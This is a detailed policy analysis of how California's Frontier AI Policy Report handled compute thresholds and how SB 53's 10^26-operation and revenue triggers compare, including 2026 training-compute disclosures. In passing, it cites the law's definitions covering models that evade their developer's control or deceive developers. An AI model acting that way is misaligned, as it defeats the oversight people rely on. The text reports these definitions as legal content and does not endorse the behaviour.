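According to its own list of changes, the working group strengthened its critique of thresholds based only on training compute and put more emphasis on updating. It also mentioned algorithmic efficiency and distillation, which became two of the five weaknesses listed in the final text. The group added material on companies that modify someone else's model, and it suggests in a footnote that lawmakers may want to give them different duties from the original developer.

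Other parts of the chapter hardly changed. MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance* (2025), an account of the draft by a firm that tracks state legislation, quotes the draft's statement that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary tools". It also quotes the draft's advice that lawmakers should be able to replace a metric as well as adjust its value. Both passages appear word for word in the final executive summary.

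The idea of a filter predated the report. A month before the draft came out, the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own association, took a position close to the June wording. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) said that compute thresholds were "at best used as an initial filter". The Forum feared that such thresholds would miss small models with harmful capabilities and flood evaluators with large harmless ones. Bommasani and colleagues credit the idea to four earlier works, including an essay that Bommasani published in 2023.

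### The consultation

Twenty-four outside experts reviewed the draft, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan. The public then had three weeks to comment, until 8 April. Academia, industry and civil society each contributed at least a quarter of the more than 60 submissions.

The working group summarized the comments without naming anyone. Many commenters stressed that thresholds must adapt as circumstances change, which the group took as a consensus. Some considered compute thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the report to dismiss them more firmly because compute is a limited proxy for risk. Everyone who addressed the subject acknowledged that compute thresholds have significant flaws. The group didn't say how many people took each side, so it's unclear whether the firmer wording reflects what most of them wanted.

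Some organizations published their submissions, but few of them wrote much about compute. This may be partly because of the feedback form. Its questions were broad, such as what respondents found valuable and which factors would affect AI governance in California, and scoping appeared only in a list of the draft's chapters.

Arnold and Bernardo, of the Institute for Law & AI, gave the most detailed response on thresholds. They agreed with the draft that compute combined with other measures was better than developer-level thresholds. They called compute an "excellent initial filter" and asked the working group to recommend pairing it with capability tests. They also thought compute gives companies clarity, because most models are far enough from a threshold that their developers know which side they fall on.

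They worried mainly that legislators would provide no way to update the threshold. They cited SB 1047 as an example, saying that its final text allowed only inflation adjustments. That was true of the $100 million test but not of the operation count, which the bill would have let a state agency reset from 2027. In the institute's wider set of comments, *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) likewise ask lawmakers to make a capable body responsible for regular updates.

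The Center for Democracy & Technology wrote only two sentences about thresholds. It welcomed the draft's discussion of how cost-based thresholds and other metrics could complement compute, and said the subject deserved further investigation.

The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, argued in its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* that the biggest unknown is the risk from how people use a model. Summarizing a restaurant menu and summarizing a patient's symptoms are the same technical task, but a mistake in the second can do far more harm. The feedback doesn't mention compute, but this is an argument against relying on any measure of the model alone, including a capability test. The Alliance wanted each company in the supply chain to manage the risks it understands best, and pointed out that the EU's AI Act gives open-source models some exemptions.

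The App Association's *Comments of ACT* (2025), written for small software companies, similarly asked for oversight scaled to the risks of each use. Fathom, which was sponsoring a California bill on private certification of AI developers, warned that rules based on today's models could quickly become outdated. It proposed that expert bodies licensed by the state set the standards and revise them as models improve. A body whose methods became obsolete would lose its license. Fathom didn't discuss thresholds in detail, but its plan would move much of the work of updating standards from the legislature to these bodies.

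None of these submissions asked the working group to dismiss compute. The table compares their main suggestions on scope with the final text.

| Suggestion | Final text |
|---|---|
| Make updating central | Largely adopted as a principle, without a procedure |
| Pair compute with capability tests | Partly adopted; risk evaluations are "promising", but the text prescribes no pairing |
| Use carve-outs, tiers of duties and exemption processes | Not developed beyond the example of exempting small businesses, which was already in the draft |
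| Add four criteria for choosing a measure | Not adopted as criteria |
| Use other cost measures alongside compute | Mentioned, with a warning that they are hard to calibrate |
| Pay more attention to how people use models | Partly adopted; the type of use counts as well as the number of users |
| Favor open-source models | Not adopted in the chapter on scope; the group listed open models as a topic for further inquiry |

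A match in the table does not prove that a submission caused the change. The working group attributed its revisions to feedback, further review and the rapid pace of AI development. It also rejected or only partly accepted many of the critiques. In the final text, the working group gave compute the role that Arnold and Bernardo suggested, but was much less enthusiastic about it than they were.

### How firm is the final advice?

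Only the opening statement, that cost-level thresholds "should not be used alone", is unqualified. It applies to more than compute, because "cost-level" covers every measure of the resources that go into a model. SB 1047's threshold combined 10^26 operations with $100 million in training costs. Both are cost-level measures, so using them together arguably still goes against the recommendation, although the wording doesn't settle the point.

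The statement also leaves the additional measure unspecified. A safety law that combined compute with head count would satisfy the statement's wording but would not follow the default rule, because head count doesn't match a safety law's purpose.

The advice on how to use compute is much more tentative. "If used at all" leaves open whether to use a compute threshold. "May function best" compares the filter only with other uses of compute, not with having no compute threshold. A legislature could therefore follow the advice by relying on risk evaluations alone or by using compute to decide which models to evaluate.

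It is harder to say whether a law follows the advice if its duties begin as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues want the filter to identify "entities that may warrant greater scrutiny", but they don't define scrutiny. Suppose a law requires every developer above the threshold to publish a safety plan. If publishing the plan counts as scrutiny, the law uses compute as a filter, but it also uses compute alone, because no other measure determines who must publish. The two pieces of advice are easier to reconcile if crossing the threshold leads to a second test, and only the result of that test triggers the heavier duties.

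The word "entities" also suggests that this filter selects developers, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's selects models. If the developer of Alder, the large dangerous model in the earlier example, had also made Clover, the small model distilled from it, a filter for developers could bring both under scrutiny, while a filter for models would catch only Alder. However, Bommasani and colleagues use "entities" throughout the chapter for whoever a threshold covers, so they may not have intended this difference.

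The California Frontier AI Policy Report leaves other choices to lawmakers. It mentions 10^25 and 10^26 operations as existing thresholds or examples, but endorses neither and suggests no other number. It also gives no formula for combining compute with other measures, so it doesn't settle whether a model must meet all the thresholds (an AND rule) or any one of them (an OR rule).

The report also doesn't name a California body to update the threshold, set a timetable, or propose a Californian equivalent of the EU's scientific panel. It says "they" should monitor how developers divide compute between training and use, but doesn't make clear who "they" are.

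The report's vagueness was partly deliberate, because the working group had decided not to support or oppose any particular bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had endorsed SB 1047, had already told CalMatters that the draft was progress but that he wanted more specific proposals about what companies should do. On thresholds, the final version gave more detail about the weaknesses of compute than about what a law should contain.

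### What the summaries changed

Press and law-firm summaries often omitted these qualifications. CalMatters listed the draft's main recommendations in March without mentioning thresholds. After the final version came out, Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, wrote that training compute thresholds may be the "most attractive option" for policymakers. The quotation is accurate, but Bommasani and colleagues were only comparing compute thresholds with other cost-level metrics. The blog left out that limit, the advice not to use compute alone, and the suggestion to use it as a first filter. A reader would conclude that the working group favored compute thresholds, which is closer to the tone of the March draft.

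Another law-firm blog post, FBM Perspectives' *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, makes the advice sound more like a finished plan. It describes three tiers of duties: light transparency rules for low-risk systems, testing and disclosure for medium-risk ones, and full outside evaluation for high-risk frontier models. It adds that officials would revisit the thresholds every year or after major advances. The report's chapter on scope contains neither the tiers nor the annual review, though both resemble what Arnold and Bernardo had asked the working group to add. The post also puts the number of public comments at more than 100, while the working group reports over 60.

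Jones Walker's headline, *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025), similarly overstates the report's scope. Bommasani and colleagues call their work a framework for policymaking, but they offer principles that lawmakers could use, not proposed regulations. They also exclude several large subjects, including the effects of AI on jobs and of data centers on the environment.

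The executive summary may have contributed to some of these misreadings. Its principle on thresholds gives computational cost and the number of users as examples of what a law might measure, and recommends matching thresholds to lawmakers' goals. It omits the advice against using compute alone and the suggestion of a first filter. A legislator who read only the summary would have learned that thresholds need updating, but not that the working group had doubts about compute, the measure most laws used.

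## How far does the trigger in SB 53 follow the report?

In July 2025 an Assembly committee quoted the report's advice about a first filter at length, and Wiener responded by adding a test of company revenue to the bill's scope. As enacted, SB 53 places its heavier duties only on developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. Neither test measures what a model can do or how people use it, though Bommasani and colleagues had called both "promising" grounds for a threshold in a safety law.

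### From whistleblowers to 10^26 operations

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 and amended it on 27 February, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes the February version as largely a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI laboratories. The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, before the working group published its final report. The bill did not yet contain the safety duties that now make up most of the law, so the vote does not show what senators thought of them.

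On 8 July, three weeks after the report came out, Wiener amended the bill to make "large developers" publish safety protocols and transparency reports and tell the state about serious incidents. The bill defined a large developer as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. MultiState noted that the definition had no dollar test, unlike those in SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill that had just passed that state's legislature. On 9 July Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, announced that the amendments would codify the working group's recommendations. On thresholds, the amendments did nearly the opposite of what the group had recommended, because the bill now relied on training compute alone, though the Attorney General could have changed the definition from 2027.

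In one respect, the July text was closer to the report than the final law is. Roughly like a filter for "entities", it used compute to select companies and then extended their duties to their smaller foundation models. A company could leave a model out of its safety protocol only if it explained how it had decided that the model posed no material catastrophic risk. If the developer of Alder, the large dangerous model in the earlier example, had also made the distilled Clover, it would have had to cover Clover or explain leaving it out.

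### A revenue test in response to the report

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in *SB 53 (Wiener)*, its analysis for a hearing on 16 July, that the working group considered compute alone an imperfect basis for deciding which developers to cover. It quoted the group's conclusion that compute thresholds, "if used at all", may work best as an initial filter. The committee wrote that "in response to these concerns", Wiener had agreed that a large developer would also need annual gross revenues above $100 million. The committee took this figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier.

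Revenue does not address any of the report's five concerns about compute. A company's sales do not measure how efficient its algorithms are, how long its models reason before answering, or whether it distilled them from stronger ones. The committee's quotation also stops just before the paragraph in which Bommasani and colleagues discuss risk evaluations and downstream impact. The committee made the change to spare smaller startups. That aim is legitimate, and the report gives revenue as a suitable measure for it, but it is different from making compute a better proxy for risk.

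The committee's draft of the amended bill also dropped a proposed finding that 10^26 operations "captures only highly resourced developers", those spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their models. If that finding was right, the compute test already excluded startups and the revenue test was almost redundant. Otherwise, the amendment released some developers of very large models, those with modest means, from every duty in the bill.

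### The September text

The bill changed again on 2 and 5 September. For a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published a second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which listed more than a dozen ways Wiener had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. The revenue test rose from $100 million to $500 million. The bill no longer covered foundation models below the compute threshold, even if their developer had larger ones. It also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Attorney General lost the power to redefine who was covered.

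The September text was broader than the July one for the smallest developers, though, because it created a lower tier of duties for everyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. The table shows how the three versions would apply to three hypothetical developers, each with one such model.

| Developer's annual revenue | Text of 8 July | After the July hearing | Text of 5 September, as enacted |
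|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | All duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Basic duties |
| $2 billion | All duties | All duties | All duties |

The Assembly passed this version by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September. The Senate agreed to it the next day by 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### Whom the law covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the enacted text, defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinctive tasks. Such a model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether on integers or on floating-point numbers. Counting integer operations prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by training with whole numbers.

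The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the initial run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered, although neither stage alone would reach the threshold. This rule is broader than the one *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended in 2024, which counted only the initial run. The definition does not mention the computation used to generate artificial training data or to train a teacher model. Clover would therefore seem to count as a model of 10^24 operations, even though it learned from one above the threshold.

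Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use at least 10^26 operations on it. On a plain reading, a startup that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing power is not a frontier developer, because the startup has not used 10^26 operations itself. SB 53 therefore gives most companies that modify models no duties, whereas the report had suggested separate duties for them and SB 1047 would have covered those that fine-tuned such models on a large enough scale.

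A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenues, together with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. The July amendment had counted only the developer's own revenue, so a rich company could have avoided the threshold by training its models in a subsidiary with no revenue. The final wording prevents that, but it does not cover a laboratory with little revenue whose funding comes from investors without a controlling stake.

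The duties concern *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risk from information that people could find in similar form elsewhere. The committee tied this part of the law to the working group's advice that policymakers look at marginal risk, the risk that models add beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed.

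| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None required | Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk; review it every year; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish seven basic facts, including the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use | Summarize assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
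| Models used inside the company | None required | Send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, by default every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No additional duty |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Make none about following the framework |
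| Employees who report dangers | Do not silence or punish staff responsible for these risks | Provide an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates to those who use it |

Some published summaries mix up the two columns. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says every frontier developer must publish summaries of risk assessments, but the statute requires them only from large ones. The seven basic facts are much easier to provide. Three are in the table, and the other four are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces.

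Enforcement also differs between the tiers. Both the committee and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *SB 53* (2025), say the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes its report would break the law but apparently would not face that fine.

### Is compute used alone?

SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both 10^26 operations of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue. Compute alone does not trigger them, so the law satisfies the wording of the report's one unqualified piece of advice on compute.

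Compute is the only numerical test for the basic duties. The model must also be a foundation model, but that condition concerns the model's breadth. The duties therefore don't apply to a specialized biological tool, however dangerous, but do apply to a harmless general-purpose chatbot trained with enough compute. Taken literally, this tier does what Bommasani and colleagues advised against.

SB 53's departure from the report matters less than it would in a stricter law. Heim and Koessler accept compute as a trigger for duties that are light and easy to reverse, and publishing a page of basic facts about a model is a very light duty. Reporting incidents takes a developer little work until an incident occurs, a point the report makes about incident reporting in general. If a model just above the threshold proves harmless, its developer has wasted very little effort.

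The basic tier is harder to describe as a first filter, because passing 10^26 operations does not by itself lead to a closer look at the model. The next test is the developer's revenue, and a developer that earns too little has no duty to assess its model. Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and both models can help with cyberattacks. The company with $2 billion in revenue must assess the danger and summarize its findings. The company with $50 million does not have to do either, though it must publish a web address and a release date.

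### Revenue where the report discussed risk

Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against the usual measures of company size, partly because these could cover huge firms from other industries and because small developers can build risky models. The compute test solves the first problem but not the second.

In a joint letter that the committee reprinted in September, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet quoted the same caution against the bill and urged Wiener to focus on "model risk, not developer size". Like the report, they gave DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model. This is a fair reading of the report. But the three business groups also wrote that the bill covered models above 10^26 operations only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue, which overlooks the basic tier. Their example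 also doesn't support just deleting the revenue test. That would bring in a company like DeepSeek only if it had trained a model above the compute threshold, and the worry is that such companies can build influential models below that threshold.

The best defense of the revenue test comes from the report's default rule that lawmakers should choose measures to match their purposes. In its findings, the Legislature states that it wants both to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from "the very most advanced" systems and to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Compute serves the first purpose as a proxy, and revenue seems to serve the second directly, so the law may reasonably use both tests.

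This defense is flawed because the compute test already spares companies behind the frontier. The revenue test spares only companies that have trained a model above 10^26 operations, which puts them at the frontier by the law's own definition. Anthropic made the same mistake in its letter of support when it praised the bill for exempting smaller companies "less likely to develop powerful models", since the revenue test applies only to companies that have already developed one.

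The exemption also may not save such a company much. Suppose, for illustration, that writing a safety framework and summarizing risk assessments cost an additional $1 million a year. That would be about 1.4% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a training run of 10^26 operations, and a developer that can raise $70 million can probably raise the rest. The true cost depends on how thorough the assessments are, since SB 53 sets no minimum. But with requirements this light, startups have less to fear from SB 53 than they did from SB 1047, so they have less need of an exemption.

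SB 53 also differs from earlier bills in using revenue. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, both used $100 million in computing costs. The Future of Privacy Forum observed that the revenue test could cover a different group of companies. For example, both earlier bills would have applied in full to a startup that spends $150 million on one very large model and earns $20 million a year, but SB 53 gives that startup only the basic duties. Neither training cost nor revenue measures danger, but training cost at least rises with the size of the model.

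The revenue test also lags behind a company's growth. Suppose a company earns $50 million in 2026, releases a frontier model in January 2027 and earns $900 million that year. It remains outside the upper tier until the end of 2027, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. It could release several versions of a very popular model in that time without publishing a risk assessment.

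### Evaluations as a duty

SB 53 uses risk evaluations only after the trigger has been met. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also describe its use of outside evaluators.

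These provisions grew out of the July hearing. The committee drew on two examples in the working group's report. Google had disclosed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The committee concluded that developers already judged danger by capability thresholds. It argued that if developers published these thresholds, outside experts could test models against them and check the companies' reports.

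For a large developer, the result looks much like the two-step process in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and it is the closest SB 53 comes to the report's idea of a first filter. The difference is that the law lets the developer choose the tests, thresholds and safeguards. Suppose one company adds safeguards when a model scores 50% on a test of hacking skill, and another waits until 80%. If a model scored 60%, only the first company would add safeguards, but both would be following the law.

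The thresholds have legal force because a large developer must comply with its own framework and can face a penalty if it doesn't. But this also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, since failing to honor a strict threshold could cost it up to $1 million, while a lax one carries no legal risk. Independent audits might have exposed weak or vague frameworks starting in 2030, but the audit requirement was dropped from the bill. The committee acknowledged that this requirement had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

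For a few weeks in the summer, the bill contained something closer to an evaluation trigger, in which a test result would have created a legal duty. Under the amendments that Wiener accepted in July, a developer would have had to report to the Attorney General within 15 days when a model first reached one of the developer's danger thresholds. The enacted definition of a critical safety incident does not include reaching a threshold. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk.

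Test results also don't affect whether the law covers a developer. A large developer whose model proves harmless still has all the duties in the second column of the table, while a small laboratory that trains a dangerous model with 10^25 operations has none of them, even if its own evaluations show the danger.

### No trigger for downstream impact

SB 53 does not count users, business customers or high-risk applications. It does count revenue, which tends to rise with a product's popularity, but the figure covers everything the whole corporate group sells. A model that millions of people download for free adds nothing to it.

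Under the report's default rule, this omission is less serious than the lack of an evaluation trigger, because SB 53 mainly addresses misuse and loss of control, not harm from widespread adoption. The omission would matter more if California relied on SB 53 to govern biased hiring tools or unreliable medical advice, which the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes.

The law collects some evidence of impact through reports of critical safety incidents. Developers must report these incidents and members of the public can, a combination that Bommasani and colleagues had recommended. But the law only encourages developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the compute threshold, so the state may learn least about harm caused by the models that the trigger misses.

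### Known early, but hard to check

SB 53 follows the report on determination time. Its definition covers a company as soon as it begins a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, and the previous year's revenue is already settled. If training spans two calendar years, the revenue that counts may change between the start of the run and the release, but this affects only companies with revenue close to $500 million.

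The trigger is weaker on external verifiability. The seven facts that a frontier developer must publish don't include a model's training compute or the developer's revenue. The law also doesn't require a developer to notify the state when it crosses the threshold, a step that Heim and Koessler had recommended. If a company publishes no transparency report, an outsider can't tell whether it has broken the law or trained a model below the threshold, which is the same null compliance problem as under New York's hiring law. The Attorney General could investigate, but would first need a reason to suspect that a particular model was large enough. Requiring each developer to publish an estimate of its training compute would have reduced the problem with little added burden.

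Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports another worry, that the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". Companies might train models just below 10^26 operations or arrange their businesses to stay under $500 million. The two-tier design makes the revenue cliff smaller than it was in July, when a company that crossed $100 million went from no duties to all of them. Counting affiliates' revenue also makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting up a business on paper. Companies have little reason to train a weaker model just to avoid publishing a short document, though a large company close to the compute threshold would also avoid the safety framework.

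### "Seeks to implement the report's recommendations"

In September the committee wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", but later in the same analysis it wrote only that the bill "incorporates some of" them. In July it had written of "major provisions and recommendations". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses was more cautious, writing that the bill "attempts to implement some of those recommendations". These changes in wording are consistent with the changes to the bill over the summer, when it lost the audits and the coverage of smaller models.

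Claims made outside the committees remained bolder. In a press release titled *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener said the bill "enacts recommendations" of the working group, while noting that the report endorsed no specific legislation. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom called the law "responsive to" the recommendations in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The same release includes a joint statement from Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, who wrote that the law "moves us towards" their principles of transparency and "trust but verify" but did not mention thresholds.

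Most of these claims concern what developers must disclose, and those are well founded. In a letter that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted, the Secure AI Project, another sponsor, listed four recommendations that the bill adopted: transparency about how developers manage risk, publication of assessments made before release, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. On scope, the group relied on the report's advice that thresholds should be easy to update, and cited the Attorney General's power to update them. Wiener had removed that power from the bill by the time the analysis appeared.

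The committee's account of scope shows the same gap. In both analyses, the committee quoted the report's description of the EU's AI Act, including the scientific panel and the regulator's freedom to consider other measures, and then wrote that SB 53 "draws inspiration" from the Act. The enacted law creates no panel to identify dangerous models that fall below 10^26 operations, and no California official can designate one.

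Defenders of the trigger mostly justify it on grounds other than fidelity to the report. The Secure AI Project stressed that a threshold of 10^26 operations would affect only companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training, and that the bill would not burden smaller ones. Brookings sees the narrow scope as a deliberate choice to regulate only systems that could endanger society as a whole, and estimates that the trigger covers about five to eight companies. That estimate is hard to reconcile with its statement that no existing model came within several orders of magnitude of the threshold, because a company is covered only if it has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold.

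In its letter, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, asked for thresholds based on capabilities, deployment and specific uses, which is close to what Bommasani and colleagues had called promising. But it criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which the bill that reached the floor didn't have. It also didn't explain which evaluations a court or regulator should trust, the practical problem that had kept the working group from recommending them outright.

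### The developers left for later

The Legislature knew that its trigger might miss some dangerous models. One of the law's findings states that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The Legislature thereby conceded much of Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that smaller models might prove equally dangerous. Newsom still signed SB 53, which was easier to accept because it requires disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. A disclosure law offers less protection to begin with, so a narrow trigger gives the public less of a "false sense of security".

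Waiting is defensible if someone will notice when it is time to act. But under the law, the state gets most of its information from developers above the threshold. Those developers watch their competitors closely and might discover that smaller models are catching up, but they have no duty to tell the state.

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's light approach but predicts that the fixed threshold will correspond less and less to the capability it was meant to capture. It cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, or grows about 1.7-fold a year. That is slower than the roughly threefold yearly gain in the earlier study led by Ho and the sixfold central estimate in the 2025 paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Even at that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed the bill would take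 about 2.5 × 10^25 by the spring of 2028. A company that trained only models of that size would have no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue.

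## Does the 10^26 line still identify frontier models in 2026?

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and added that public estimates had typically been too high. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so some of the most capable models of the year are not frontier models under California law.

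### What Anthropic counted

SB 53's total is cumulative, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. If Anthropic had counted only the initial training run, its disclosure would do little to show whether its models were under the law's 10^26 line, because reinforcement learning might have taken them past it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the same figure on social media that day. According to a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run.

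Anthropic may still be counting compute differently from the law. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, describes the figure as the compute for a single training run. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train one version of a model and another 4 × 10^25 to turn it into the next, neither run reaches the line, but the law counts both toward the second version, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, who replied in the LessWrong thread, thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI probably extend existing models in this way. A few Claude models could therefore be over the law's line even though Anthropic counts them as under it. This is unlikely to explain the whole disclosure, since Anthropic says many of the models used considerably less than 10^26.

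The disclosure also covers only released models. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts include three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. The disclosure doesn't show whether these three exceed the 10^26 line, so the public can't tell whether SB 53's duty to report on models used internally applies to Anthropic's most capable model.

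### Which models are above the line?

Nesov had estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. He worked partly from what Anthropic probably earns on each token it sells, which gives a clue to the size of the model. His earlier assumptions were 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. With the usual factor of six, that gives

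6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

After the disclosure he suggested 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

Neither change is extreme, but the second total is a quarter of the first. A larger model is also trained on more text, so the number of parameters enters the calculation twice and any error in it is squared.

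Nesov also changed his hardware assumption from about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips working with 8-bit numbers to about 25,000 working with 16-bit numbers, which the chips process at half the speed. SB 53 counts operations regardless of precision, so an outsider who knew exactly how many chips a company had used and for how long, but not the number format, could still be wrong by a factor of two about the legal total.

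He now guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below the line and Opus 5.0 possibly so, while Opus 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models may well be above it. He uses 3 × 10^26 operations as an illustrative figure for Fable 5.0. He guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for a still larger model that he expects to start training in January 2027, a quarter of his previous estimate. These are one commentator's guesses, and the disclosure had just shown that his earlier one was several times too high. They are consistent with Anthropic's wording, since "most" models allows for a few large exceptions.

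Even less information is public about other companies' training compute. Leading laboratories usually keep it secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report. McCandlish accepted that publishing Anthropic's figure had a downside. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss that the company's models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, reached after initial training. Outsiders can't calculate training compute from loss, because a developer with better data and algorithms reaches the same loss with less compute.

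McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their figures. If he is right, competitors' models are more likely to be above the line than Claude models of the same ability. Based on Nesov's revised estimate for Opus, a company half as efficient as Anthropic would need about 1.5 × 10^26 operations to match it. SB 53 would cover that company's model but not the equally capable Opus.

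The disclosure also affects the April 2025 forecast by Kumar and Manning, who expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and about 81 above 10^26. It is too early to check the forecast, and nobody outside the companies can make an exact count. Such forecasts start from public estimates of existing models, which Kaplan says were typically too high for Claude. A fourfold overestimate like Nesov's wrongly places a model above 10^26 but doesn't change whether it is above 10^25, so the forecast for California's line is less certain than the one for the EU's.

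How much doubt this casts on the forecast depends on why the estimates were wrong. If every estimate were four times too high and training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the models would pass 10^26 a year later than forecast. If developers are instead improving models through better algorithms and letting training runs grow more slowly, the number of models above 10^26 could stay well below the forecast.

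### What a smaller model escapes

A model trained with 7.3 × 10^25 operations is below the 10^26 line, even if it is more capable than anything its developer has released before. The developer's duties under SB 53 depend on whether the company has also trained, or begun to train, another model above the line. The table assumes annual revenue of more than $500 million.

| Duty | Developer has another model above the line | Developer has none |
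|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report on the smaller model | No | No |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes, but for its frontier models | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, but for its frontier models | No |
| Report critical safety incidents involving the smaller model | Encouraged, not required | No |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | No |

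The wording of each duty limits its reach. The National Law Review says a transparency report is due when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The California Legislature's bill text refers to risks from a developer's internal use of "its frontier models". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that SB 53 requires frameworks to cover internal deployment because models can be dangerous before the public has access to them, but that part of the law is also about frontier models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so, read literally, even the ban on misleading statements may not stop a developer from giving false reassurance about the smaller model.

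The left-hand column probably describes Anthropic. One training run above the line makes a company a frontier developer, and the definition covers anyone who "has trained" such a model, with no time limit. If Nesov is right about Fable and Mythos, Anthropic must have a safety framework whatever it trains next.

Developers often publish the documents anyway. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that a company can put the facts required for a transparency report in a system card or model card, the technical documents that laboratories were already releasing with new models before SB 53. Anthropic published one for Opus 4.5, which Nesov thinks is probably below the line, and results from an alignment evaluation of Opus 4.7 are also public. The public has therefore lost less information so far than the table suggests.

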